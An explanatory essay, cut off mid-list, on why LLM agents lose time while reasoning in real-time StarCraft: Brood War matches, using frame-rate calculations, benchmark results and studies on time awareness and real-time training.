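The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because the pauses also change which strategies work well. A lone Probe is much less effective against an opponent that can think for a minute while the game is paused. If the game keeps running, a slow player may do best with cannons and other defences that shoot without orders. An agent should therefore know before the match whether the game will pause while it thinks.

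## What does a pause for thought cost in the game?

A match that pauses while an agent thinks and one that keeps running need slightly different loops between the agent and the game. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, and Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, set out both loops for simpler games. In the synchronous loop, the game waits for the agent. In the real-time loop, the game takes a step at every update interval, whether or not the agent has an order ready. For an ordinary harness they look roughly like this:

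```
SYNCHRONOUS                         REAL-TIME

while the game is not over:         while the game is not over:
    look at the game                    look at the game, unless mid-thought
    think until an order is ready       think for one update interval

if no order is ready:

order = default
    game takes one step                 game takes one step
```

When the agent sends nothing, the game applies a default, or null action. In Wen and colleagues' version of Snake, the snake keeps going in the same direction, while in their cooking game the cook stands still. In Brood War, workers keep mining and soldiers finish their current move, but a Barracks stands idle once it has finished its last queued Marine.

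A shorter update interval means more time pressure. At "Fastest", Brood War updates every frame, or every 42 milliseconds. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces two tokens in that time, too few to finish an order, so nearly every step gets the default action. Codex Astra at xhigh averaged 12.6 actions a minute. The game takes more than 1,400 steps a minute at "Fastest", so at least 99% of them would have passed without an order.

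Schneider and colleagues point out that the second loop turns into the first if the interval is long enough. Suppose Brood War took one step every ten minutes and no agent thought for more than five. An order would always be ready, so the default would never apply. The agent would have to wait for the next step, but nothing in the game would change in the meantime. Similarly, correspondence chess has a clock, but players can mostly ignore it because they have days for each move.

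### From tokens to frames

Thinking time follows a simple formula:

thinking time = number of tokens × time per token

Wen and colleagues checked this formula against the real running times of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Running time increased almost exactly linearly with the number of tokens, at 0.047 seconds per token, or about 21 tokens a second. Each run also took a constant 335 seconds that the formula leaves out. This time was evidently spent on things other than writing, such as waiting for the company's servers to respond.

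Now assume that the game runs at "Fastest", rounded to 24 frames a second, and that the model writes 50 tokens a second. The second number is only a round figure, since Swerdlow doesn't report how fast his models wrote. If the model thinks for 2,000 tokens, or about three pages of text, the pause comes to:

2,000 tokens ÷ 50 tokens per second = 40 seconds

40 seconds × 24 frames per second = 960 frames

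The documentation of BWAPI, the programming interface for bots, gives build times in frames. A worker takes 300 frames, a Marine 360 and a Zealot 600. Blizzard Entertainment lists a Probe, the Protoss worker, at 20 and a Zealot at 40, in units of 15 frames that are easy to mistake for seconds. Fifteen frames last about a second at "Normal" speed, but at "Fastest" a Probe takes only 12.5 seconds.

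Zealots and Marines have a top speed of 4. In a forum thread by fat_flying_pigs (2010), *Unit Movement and Attack Speed*, another player explains that this means 4 pixels a frame. A map tile is 32 pixels wide, so a Zealot crosses a tile in 8 frames.

This is what one building of each kind could have made, and how far a Zealot could have walked, while a model wrote 2,000 tokens at three different speeds:

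| Tokens per second | Pause | Frames | Workers | Marines | Zealots | Zealot's walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 95 s | 2,270 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 284 tiles |
| 50 | 40 s | 960 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 120 tiles |
| 200 | 10 s | 240 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 30 tiles |

Many competitive maps are 128 tiles across. While its opponent spends 40 seconds thinking between orders, a Zealot could walk from its own base to the other end of the map, or nearly that far if the path winds around cliffs.

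At "Normal" speed, the same 40 seconds would cost only about 600 frames and two workers.

### Idle production

The most predictable loss is the units the player didn't order during the pause. In the 40-second example, a player with one main building misses out on three workers and part of a fourth. The player returns with more money, but saving money doesn't help a player reach a given set of units and buildings sooner. For this reason, the planner in Churchill and Buro's *Build Order Optimization in StarCraft* (2011), which looks for the fastest way to such a goal, starts everything as soon as the player can afford it.

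They also estimated from professional games that a worker brings in 0.045 minerals per frame, or about 65 a minute at "Fastest". Players have found similar rates. In *Fighting Spirit mining rates*, iopq measured between 60 and 76 a minute on the map Fighting Spirit, depending on which mineral patch the worker used.

At that rate, a player's four starting workers earn 0.18 minerals per frame. Training workers non-stop from one main building costs 50 minerals every 300 frames, or 0.17 per frame. So from the start, the building limits how fast a player can add workers. Minerals saved up during a pause can't make up for the lost time, because the building still trains workers one by one. The Zerg are a partial exception, because their main building stores up to three larvae and can turn them all into workers at once.

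If one of two Protoss players in the same position pauses for 960 frames while the other keeps training Probes, and both then train without a break, the player who paused stays 3.2 Probes behind on average and earns about 207 fewer minerals a minute. Three minutes after the pause, that player has mined about 670 fewer minerals. The other player spent about 160 minerals on the extra Probes, so the net shortfall is about 510, enough for five Zealots.

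The loss compounds if the other player invests the difference. legionbot's *Worker Payoff Time* (2015) estimates that it takes about 65 seconds to train a worker and earn back its cost. After that, the worker's income is profit, which can go towards a second main building that trains more workers. The lead stops growing this way once the mineral fields get crowded and workers have to wait for one another. Churchill and Buro's flat rate doesn't account for this crowding.

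Much of this loss is avoidable, though. Terran and Protoss buildings accept up to five units in a queue, so an agent can give its orders first and think afterwards. A Probe takes 12.5 seconds to produce, enough time for 625 tokens at 50 tokens a second. A full queue of five takes just over a minute, enough for 3,125 tokens. But the player pays for the whole queue in advance. Five Probes cost 250 minerals, which is a lot early in the game and could delay the first Gateway, the building that trains Zealots. Players also need enough supply buildings, such as Pylons, or production stops regardless of the queue.

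### Late response

A 40-second pause does no harm if nobody attacks, but the same pause a minute later can be ruinous if the opponent attacks.

A Probe can see 256 pixels, and a Zealot walks that far in 64 frames. If a Probe at the edge of the base is the first to spot the Zealot, the defender has 2.7 seconds of warning. An agent that generates 50 tokens a second can produce 133 tokens in that time. An agent that reasons for 2,000 tokens will not respond before the Zealot reaches the Probe.

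According to Blizzard's numbers, the Zealot can deal 16 points of damage roughly every 22 frames in the meantime. A Probe can take 40, so it dies after three attacks. If the next Probe were always within reach, the Zealot could kill 14 in 960 frames. In a real game it has to walk between them, so it would kill fewer. But Astra had only about 15 workers on average at five minutes, so losing even seven would set a player back badly.

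An agent can limit this risk before it starts to think by keeping soldiers at home, where they attack nearby enemies without an order, and posting a scout outside the base for earlier warning. If a unit spots the Zealot 60 tiles away, the defender has 20 seconds, enough to generate about 1,000 tokens. If the agent has built no soldiers, the warning helps only if it leaves enough time to pull workers off the minerals to fight.

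### Orders based on a stale state

The third loss comes from orders that arrive but fit an earlier moment of the game. Schneider and colleagues call this the stale state problem. In one of Wen and colleagues' games of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent planned a route. By the time the plan was ready, the snake had left the route's starting point, and following the route led it into a wall.

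The same can easily happen in Brood War. An agent might see an enemy Zealot beside its minerals and sensibly decide to send two nearby Zealots of its own to that spot. If the decision takes 40 seconds, the enemy may have moved on to the Gateway and one of the defenders may be dead. The order then sends the other defender to an empty patch of ground, so the agent has lost 40 seconds and also used its next order badly.

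Information about the game goes out of date at different rates. A moving soldier's position is out of date within a second, while the enemy's main building will almost certainly be in the same place a minute later. Some orders also stay useful longer than others. An order to attack a unit still works after the target has moved, provided the player can see it, whereas an order to go to a spot may not. Brood War also has an attack-move order, which sends soldiers to a place and has them fight whatever they meet on the way. It suits a slow player because it leaves some of the decision to the game.

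An agent could also check the game again just before acting. But that takes another pass through the loop, and if the agent reasons at length about what it sees, its information will be out of date again by the time it acts.

Stale orders are hard to tell from bad play. Schneider and colleagues divide failures into real-time errors, where an agent fails because it didn't act in time, and logic errors, where it reasons wrongly about the current state and acts on it. Idle production and late responses fit the first kind. A stale order fits neither very well, because the agent did act, and although the order is wrong for the current state, the reasoning may have been fine for the state the agent saw. To tell a stale order from a blunder in a replay, a viewer would need to know when the agent last looked at the game.

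### The 43 minutes of game G043

In game G043, Grok 4.6 at xhigh effort never built a combat unit, and slow thinking looks like a good explanation. Swerdlow counted 11,138 reasoning tokens and only six batches of commands.

The numbers don't fit that reading well. At 50 tokens a second, 11,138 tokens take about 3.7 minutes, or about 9% of the game. At the 21 tokens a second that Wen and colleagues measured for DeepSeek, they take just under nine minutes. To fill all 43 minutes, Grok would have had to write about four tokens a second.

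The tokens average about 1,860 per batch, close to the 2,000 in the worked example. Each batch may therefore have taken Grok most of 40 seconds, with the losses that such a delay brings. But there were only six batches, about seven minutes apart on average.

At "Fastest", 43 minutes is about 62,000 frames. Even with four minutes spent thinking, a single Barracks has time to train more than 150 Marines. Minerals needn't have been a problem either. If the four starting workers survived, they could mine about 11,000 in that time, and 150 Marines cost 7,500, plus the supply buildings to support them.

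Something else must account for most of the 39 minutes. Grok may not have been running for long stretches. Coding agents normally stop when they consider a task finished and wait for a person to reply. They can also run a command that waits for several minutes. Either would produce long gaps between batches without using any reasoning tokens. Swerdlow doesn't explain what, if anything, restarted an agent that had stopped.

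The harness or xAI's servers could also have been slow. If Grok made only six calls, each would have been delayed by six and a half minutes, which is far beyond normal and would suggest a fault, such as a command that hung. Grok may have made many more calls, because looking at the game doesn't count as a command batch. With 100 calls, a delay of 24 seconds each would add up to about the same total. But then Grok would have looked at the game about a hundred times and nearly always decided to do nothing, which is a problem of judgement as much as of speed.

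Or the log may have missed some tokens. The figure covers reasoning, so it may leave out the commands, any messages Grok wrote and any subagents' work. Wen and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide their models' reasoning traces. If xAI returned only a summary and Swerdlow counted that, the true number would be higher. But filling the remaining 39 minutes at 50 tokens a second would take about 118,000 more tokens, over ten times the number logged.

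Long idle gaps seem the most likely of these explanations, because they don't require a broken server or a huge error in the count. They also fit Swerdlow's impression that Grok failed to keep observing and acting. The start and end time of each model call would show whether that's right, but he gives only the totals.

The gaps don't fully explain why Grok had no army. A Terran player needs one order to build a Barracks and another, once it's finished, to train Marines. A Protoss player needs to build a Pylon and then a Gateway before training a Zealot. Six well-chosen batches of orders would have been enough for at least a few soldiers, so Grok also gave the wrong orders or gave them in a form that didn't work. Its opponent played poorly in G043 too, since it needed 43 minutes against a player with no army.

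## Why did older models play as if the game took turns?

Grok's six batches of orders in 43 minutes were an extreme case of an inactivity that Swerdlow also saw, in milder form, in other models. He reports that older models tended to play Brood War as a turn-based game, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models sometimes did the same, but overall they were "much more cognizant of the cost of thinking".

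He doesn't say which models he counts as older or how often they played as if the game took turns. OpenAI released Sol, Luna and Terra before Astra, so they are the obvious candidates. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku are hard to date because his results don't give their version numbers. He may also mean models he tried before the tournament. The agents that spent dozens of seconds deciding what to do about a lone Probe fit the description, but he doesn't say which models they were.

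An agent that sends no orders for a minute may think it is waiting for its turn, or it may know the game is running and be too slow to act. A replay can't show which. OpenAI estimates that Sol takes nearly twice as long as Astra on the same computer tasks, so some of Astra's apparent awareness may just be speed. A better sign of awareness would be an agent filling its production queues before thinking for a long time, or thinking more briefly when there are Zealots among its workers.

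### Tasks that wait

Schneider and colleagues attribute this behavior to training. Today's agents learn from coding, mathematics and computer-use tasks, and an equation doesn't change while a model works on it. If training rewards only a correct answer, a model that spends another thousand tokens checking its work loses nothing and sometimes catches a mistake. Thinking before acting is then a sensible habit to learn, except when the situation changes while the model is thinking.

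Even tests that seem to be about the passage of time often pause until the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing agents, gives the example of VendingBench, a simulated vending business. Its clock advances only when the agent acts, so an agent could spend an hour setting a price without losing a sale. Customers' purchases arrive in one batch each simulated morning.

Meta's *Gaia2* (2026) uses the same platform for tasks whose environments change on their own. OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. This fits the training explanation, since being good at other tasks didn't make the model good at time-sensitive ones. It fits just as well with the simpler explanation that GPT-5 is slow at high effort.

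### No news until the next command

The harness may also encourage the habit, because a coding agent normally sees the state of the game only when it runs a command. Its record of a real-time game therefore looks much like that of a turn-based one, with an observation, some reasoning, an order and another observation. Only details such as a larger pile of minerals or a missing building show that the game kept running while the agent reasoned.

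Swerdlow would have had trouble delivering observations to a model while it was still reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) had to leave commercial models out of the main experiments in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* because the companies' interfaces don't let anyone insert text into a model's ongoing reasoning.

Researchers gave open models mathematics and programming problems with something wrong or missing, let each model reason for between 10% and 90% of its usual length, and then inserted a correction. In one problem, the correction was that a jury's scores started at 1 instead of 0. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In roughly 80% of the errors that the corrections caused, the model treated the new information as doubtful or failed to take it in. Adding a short note, written as if the model itself had verified the correction, solved this on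 the easier mathematics problems but only partly on hard competition problems and programming.

Live updates wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from playing Brood War as if the game took turns. It might read that a Zealot has entered its base and still carry on planning a second Gateway. Telling it to hurry might not help much either. When Wu and colleagues told models to hurry in the middle of hard problems, some stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

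### Do models notice time passing?

People have a rough sense of how long they have been working on a problem, but a model has only its text to go on. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a model learns from its training how long tasks take humans, and that a prompt can include the current time. The model has no access to its own writing speed or to the time since it started writing. The same 200 tokens might take four seconds on one computer and twenty on another.

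Garikaparthi asked models to predict how long they would need for 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too high and GPT-4o's was three to four times too high, apparently because they gave the time a human would need. After some longer tasks that had taken ten minutes, GPT-4o made the opposite error and estimated that it had spent 30 seconds. Underestimating would do more damage in Brood War, because a player would believe that the enemy had only just arrived when it had been there for minutes.

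Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. They showed six open models pairs of conversations and asked which answer had taken longer to generate. Without timing information, the models were right in 67% to 92% of cases. Longer answers take longer to write, so a model can do well by comparing their lengths, which is roughly how the researchers think models judge time.

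They also built a small game, BombRush, in which an agent has to find a bomb on a grid before it goes off. Each token of reasoning shortens the countdown, which the agent sees at each step. Two of the four models tested wrote less and less as time ran out. A third was brief throughout, and the fourth cut its reasoning sharply after the first step, even in a version without a bomb. So at least some models can hurry when they see a countdown, but Brood War has no countdown to the fall of a base.

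Showing a model the time isn't always enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with human judges on whether to trust earlier information or look again, a decision that Brood War agents face constantly. Guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With them, none scored above 65%, and most models simply looked things up more often, including when the judges saw no need.

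Reminding models to be aware of the time had little or no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped some stronger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, but not most of the others. Training worked much better than either, and several small open models trained on part of the data improved greatly on scenarios they hadn't seen.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) comes closest to measuring a turn-based habit directly. In its experiment, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract, and each message used up as much time as it would take to say aloud. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message came with the remaining time. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number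 of minutes, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.

The model could negotiate and plan around a limited number of turns, but it did much worse when the limit was in seconds. The comparison isn't perfect, because turn limits are also easier in that a long message uses up no more of the limit than a short one. A plain reminder to act with urgency produced more deals than the exact countdown, so part of the problem was that the model responded poorly to time pressure even when it knew the time.

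Asking the agents to keep track of the time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest from about 2% to 36%, but GPT-5-mini went from 16% to 14%.

All these models are older than Astra. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Astra itself, along with Sol and Fable 5.1, each in its own company's harness and at maximum effort. Each agent was given 222 tasks, three times each, and asked to work for a specific length of time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock at any time.

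| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which it missed | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Astra and Sol both ran in Codex, so the harness didn't cause the difference between them. Astra, the newer model, was better at managing its time, which supports Swerdlow's impression. Sol overran 91% of the shortest requests, and short deadlines matter most in Brood War. The gap between Astra and Fable also hardly changed when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Astra in Claude Code and Fable in Codex.

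This explanation fits Fable less well. When asked to work for 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before checking the clock. It then said it was checking the time to keep to the 75 seconds, and answered a quarter of an hour into the run. Yet it came third in Brood War, ahead of every version of Sol. Swerdlow may have used a different version of Fable, and working for a requested time isn't the same as hurrying when an enemy attacks. Still, an agent evidently didn't need to be good at timekeeping to do well against these opponents.

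Better timekeeping also doesn't mean that Astra has an internal clock. When the researchers asked the agents how long a finished task had taken, Sol was typically off by only 7%. Once the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the record, Sol was off by a factor of more than five, and Astra and Fable by a factor of about 2.6. The agents had been reading the time from their own logs. It would therefore help to know whether Swerdlow's agents saw a game clock with each observation, but he doesn't say.

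Older models probably played as if the game took turns because they often didn't consider the time at all. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every message had a timestamp, but the models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. Misjudging time probably wasn't the main cause, since models usually overestimate how long their work will take, as Astra, Sol and Fable did, and an agent that overestimates how long thinking takes ought to think less.

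### Training a model against the clock

If older models played this way because they were trained on tasks that pause until the model acts, training on real-time tasks should help. Schneider and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by training Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), to play two simple games. In Frogger, a frog has to cross lanes of moving cars. In Snake, a growing snake has to collect items without hitting a wall, an obstacle or itself.

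Each game had three tasks for training and a fourth used only for testing. In Frogger's fourth task, the frog must cross the road and come back. In Snake's, the snake must eat numbered food in the right order. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task several times and training strengthens whatever it did in the more successful attempts. They measured the update interval in tokens, so the computer's speed made no difference.

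The method has three parts. First, the model practises in games that keep moving while it thinks. If a car hits the frog while the model is still working out a route, the attempt fails, however good the route would have been. Over many attempts, the model can learn when thinking for longer is worth the risk.

The model also receives observations while it reasons, whereas in ordinary training a new observation arrives only after the model has acted. To deal with the stale state problem, the software adds each observation to the model's text as soon as the game changes, so the model can notice an approaching car halfway through a thought and choose a different move.

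The time pressure rises gradually as well. Training starts with 1,600 tokens between game steps, which leaves plenty of room to think, and the interval shrinks every 40 training steps until it reaches its target after 640:

interval at training step n = 1,600 × ρ^⌊n/40⌋, with ρ = (target interval / 1,600)^(40/640)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so the interval stays the same for 40 steps at a time. For a target of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.81, so the interval shrinks by roughly a fifth after each 40 steps. For a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the game would move every 32 seconds at first and every second by the end.

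The researchers added the parts one at a time in Snake to find out what each contributes. A score of 1 means the snake collected everything. Each score is an average over 256 layouts that the model hadn't trained on, with eight attempts at each.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
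| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practice in a moving game added the most, 48 points on average. Observations during reasoning helped a great deal at 200 tokens on the familiar tasks but very little at the faster speeds, where most of the remaining gain came from increasing the pressure gradually. Each part's gain depends on what the model had already learned, so the gradual increase might have added less without the live observations. At the highest speed, the full method scored 0.60 on the new task, compared with 0.85 on the familiar ones.

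Across both games, the agent that had trained in games that wait for each move lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. The fully trained agent lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones as the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50.

The first agent's failures look very much like what Swerdlow describes. On the new Frogger task, cars hit it while it was thinking in about half its games at 400 tokens, 92% at 200 tokens and all of them at 50 tokens. It won the other half at 400 tokens, and it never lost a game by making a bad move. The fully trained agent won 69% of its games at 50 tokens.

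Schneider and colleagues also tried less thorough remedies. One baseline, S1, was trained with a fixed cap on its thinking before each move. It was never too slow, but on the new Frogger task about three-quarters of its games ended in a bad move once the interval fell to 200 tokens or fewer. Another baseline learned to act without reasoning, and on familiar tasks it scored 33 points less on average than the full method. The agent trained with the full method seems to have learned when to think, which worked better than always thinking briefly or not at all.

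AgileThinker, in which one model plans while a second picks moves from its unfinished reasoning, also did poorly. It lost 60% of its reward on familiar tasks and 52% on new ones as the pressure rose. Its average score on new tasks was 18%, the same as that of the agent trained in games that wait for each move, which supplied its underlying model. The test was hard for AgileThinker because Wen and colleagues designed it with much larger DeepSeek models and gave them at least 4,000 tokens per step, ten times the longest interval here. The result shows that adding a second, faster model couldn't make this particular small model perform well at these speeds.

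### From Frogger to Brood War

The experiment is good evidence that training can fix the fault. The agents started from the same model and trained on the same tasks for the same number of steps, and the ones that practised against the clock did far better. The evidence that training causes the fault is slightly weaker. Schneider and colleagues don't compare their agents with Qwen3-4B before training, so practising on games that waited for the agent may have created the problem or just left an existing one in place. Either way, a model that learned to make almost no bad moves in those games was nearly helpless in real time.

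These results come from one small model and two simple games, so applying them to the models in Brood War Bench is an inference, though a reasonable one. Much larger models can have the same problem. In Wen and colleagues' games, an agent using DeepSeek's R1 to plan several moves ahead scored 0.92 with plenty of time and 0.05 under the highest time pressure. Astra also kept time better than Sol in the same harness, which suggests that something changed in the model itself. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that models learn to keep time by practicing with instructions about time during reinforcement learning, but they have no evidence of what OpenAI did.

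Brood War agents also have options that Qwen3-4B lacked, such as filling a production queue or giving an attack-move order before thinking for a long time. An agent that doesn't do this may be failing to account for the time that passes, or it may just have limited knowledge of the game.

In principle, someone could try the same training in Brood War. Raising the pressure gradually requires control over how fast the world moves. Schneider and colleagues admit this is impossible in physical settings, but a game can run more slowly. Brood War's own speed settings differ by only a factor of four, compared with the factor of 32 between 1,600 and 50 tokens, but OpenBW's code is public, so a programmer could slow the game down further.

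Delayed rewards may be a bigger obstacle. In the frog game, a model that thinks for too long loses within a few steps, so training can easily connect the delay with the failure. In Brood War, a pause in the third minute may lead to a loss in the fifteenth, after hundreds of other decisions that could equally have caused it.

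## Does thinking less win more games?

Swerdlow noticed that some models did better at lower effort, and suggests that at higher effort they sometimes lost time by thinking too long. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol slightly favor lower effort, but those for Astra favor higher effort.

| Model | Effort | Wins out of 18 | APM | Cost per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra | xhigh | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
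| Astra | medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Astra | low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Sol | xhigh | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| Sol | medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| Sol | low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Terra | xhigh | 9 | 15.8 | $2.10 |
| Luna | low | 9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |

The other Terra and Luna entries finished below the top ten, so each won at most nine games. Terra therefore did at least as well at xhigh, and Luna at low, as at any of their other settings. Astra and Sol together won 29 of 36 games at xhigh, 29 at medium and 26 at low.

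Even Astra's gap between 18 wins and 14 could be luck. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would split the wins at least this unevenly if both settings were equally good. There were four losses in 36 games, and all four fell on the same side:

p = 2 × C(18,4) / C(36,4) = 2 × 3,060 / 58,905 ≈ 0.10

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k games out of n, and the factor of 2 is there because the losses could all have fallen on either side. Researchers usually call a difference real only if p is below 0.05. For Sol's 13 wins against 11, p is about 0.72.

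The p-value of 0.10 is also a little too low, because the Astra entrants played one another and the game between xhigh and low counts in both records. Against the sixteen other systems, Astra won all 16 games at xhigh and either 13 or 14 at low, depending on who won the game between low and medium, which gives a p-value of 0.23 or 0.48 respectively. If Sol's advantage at medium over xhigh is as large as its results suggest, a test would need nearly 300 games at each setting to have a good chance of detecting it.

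### Why quick play cost more

Lowering reasoning effort from xhigh to low roughly doubled actions per minute (APM) for both models. A model that reasons less on each pass through its loop gets through more passes in a minute. But the extra actions didn't clearly lead to more wins. Across the ten best systems, the correlation between APM and wins is about −0.14, which is close to zero.

Cost rose roughly in step with APM in these games, which is odd because people usually lower the effort to save money. Astra's cost per game divided by its APM was between 82 and 88 cents at all three settings, and Sol's was between 40 and 51 cents. If the games were about equally long, each action cost nearly the same regardless of how much the model thought.

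The likely reason is that the model rereads the record of the game so far on every pass, and providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. A quick agent writes less each time but rereads the record more often. Low-effort games may also have lasted longer, which would explain part of the cost, but Swerdlow doesn't give average lengths.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested Astra on 100 short computer games, where low effort did save money. An attempt cost $2.76 on average at low effort and $4.50 at xhigh. Astra spent a little over 60 cents a minute at either setting, so the savings came from shorter attempts, which lasted 4.3 minutes at low effort and 7.2 at xhigh. A Brood War agent can save money by finishing early only if it wins or loses.

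### The same tasks at different speeds

Aggarwal and Welleck could also slow down or pause their games, which makes them a much cleaner test of effort than Brood War. In one game, the agent must enter a code by clicking keys that keep moving around the screen. Astra saw only screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard.

At normal speed, Astra solved 8% of the games at low effort and 9% at xhigh, a difference of one game. With the games running 64 times slower, it solved 42% at low and 57% at xhigh. When the games paused until Astra acted, it solved 58% at low and 75% at xhigh, a gain of 17 points. Low effort didn't solve more games in any of these settings, but at normal speed it solved almost as many and was cheaper.

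Other models got worse. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 tasks, such as winning a live auction or steering a snake to five apples, and tested six of the models at low and high effort under three clocks. The paused clock stops while the model reasons, and the wall clock runs in real time. The token clock advances the task by one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, so a fast server gives no advantage.

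Higher effort helped all six models when the clock paused, but the results were mixed when time counted. On the token clock, Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30%, while Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 24% to 36%. On the wall clock, Sol fell from 16% to 8%. That drop is only four tasks out of 50, so the individual changes are unreliable.

It helps to compare how much of its paused score each model kept once the clock ran:

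| Test | Model and effort | Paused | Running | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, normal speed | Astra, low | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| | Astra, xhigh | 75% | 9% | 12% |
| Tang and colleagues, wall clock | Sol, low | 42% | 16% | 38% |
| | Sol, high | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues, token clock | Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 71% |
| | Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 43% |

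More thinking raises a model's running score only if its paused score rises by a larger factor than the share of that score it keeps in the running game falls. Sol's paused score rose by a factor of 1.4, but the share it kept fell to little more than a third of its former value, so its running score halved. Astra's gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

In one failure, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds for each move in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. At high effort, it noted the deadline but kept checking the coordinates of the stones. Its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds, so it ran out of time.

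Quick models make different mistakes from slower ones. Tang and colleagues had an AI judge sort 2,326 failed attempts by main cause, and it attributed 19% to badly judged thinking time. That share was only 0.7% for three models with no effort setting, two of which return decisions directly instead of writing out text. But these three models acted when they should have waited, or waited when they should have acted, in 26% of their failures, compared with 13% for the other models at low effort and 10% at high effort.

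*The World Won't Wait* (2026) compares two models and shows that speed can matter more than good reasoning when a game doesn't pause. GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, a faster decision model, in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, both models scored poorly, but Jev averaged 13.5 points out of 100 and Sol only 1.5.

Astra's results didn't suffer at xhigh in Brood War, perhaps because its opponents were too slow to exploit its pauses. A long pause does little harm if the other player is also thinking, and many Brood War decisions, such as which building to put up next, still make sense half a minute later. Astra at xhigh might do much worse against a quick bot.

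### Reactive agents and planning agents

The tests so far compare effort settings, which are fairly vague instructions to think more or less. Wen and colleagues controlled the time for each move directly in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which contains three games:

- In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. A quicker crossing scores higher.
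- In Snake, apples disappear after a while, and a greedy snake can trap itself against walls, obstacles or its own body.
- In Overcooked, the player makes onion soup with a partner that follows a script and changes its plans at random.

Each game has three difficulty levels. At higher levels, Freeway takes more steps to cross, Snake has more obstacles, and Overcooked has a longer kitchen counter to walk around. The game advances one step after every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the setting. Each agent played 32 times per setting, four times on each of eight versions of the game. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the best result in any run.

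The reactive agent used DeepSeek's V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose one move at each step. The planning agent used R1, which reasons at length, and planned a sequence of moves before carrying it out.

With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent averaged 0.89 on the easy games and 0.15 on the hard ones. It always acted on time but didn't look far enough ahead. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest apple, which left it no way to avoid a collision three steps later.

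The planning agent had the opposite problem. These are the average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, along with those of AgileThinker, which combines both kinds of agent:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent never used more than 4,000 tokens, so its score stayed the same. The planning agent was more than twice as good with plenty of time, but nearly useless without it. How much time it needed for planning to be worthwhile also depended on the game. With 16,000 tokens per step, the planning agent scored 0.40 in Snake against the reactive agent's 0.48, but it was still far ahead in Freeway and Overcooked.

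Even the highest time pressure here is low compared with Brood War's. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, DeepSeek takes about three minutes to generate 4,000 tokens, and Brood War at "Fastest" runs about 4,500 frames in that time. The scores show a lot about the trade-off between speed and quality, but not which balance works best in Brood War.

### How AgileThinker runs both at once

AgileThinker runs R1 and V3 side by side, as a planning thread and a reactive thread:

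1. R1 receives a snapshot of the game and starts working out a sequence of moves. It doesn't see any changes while it reasons.
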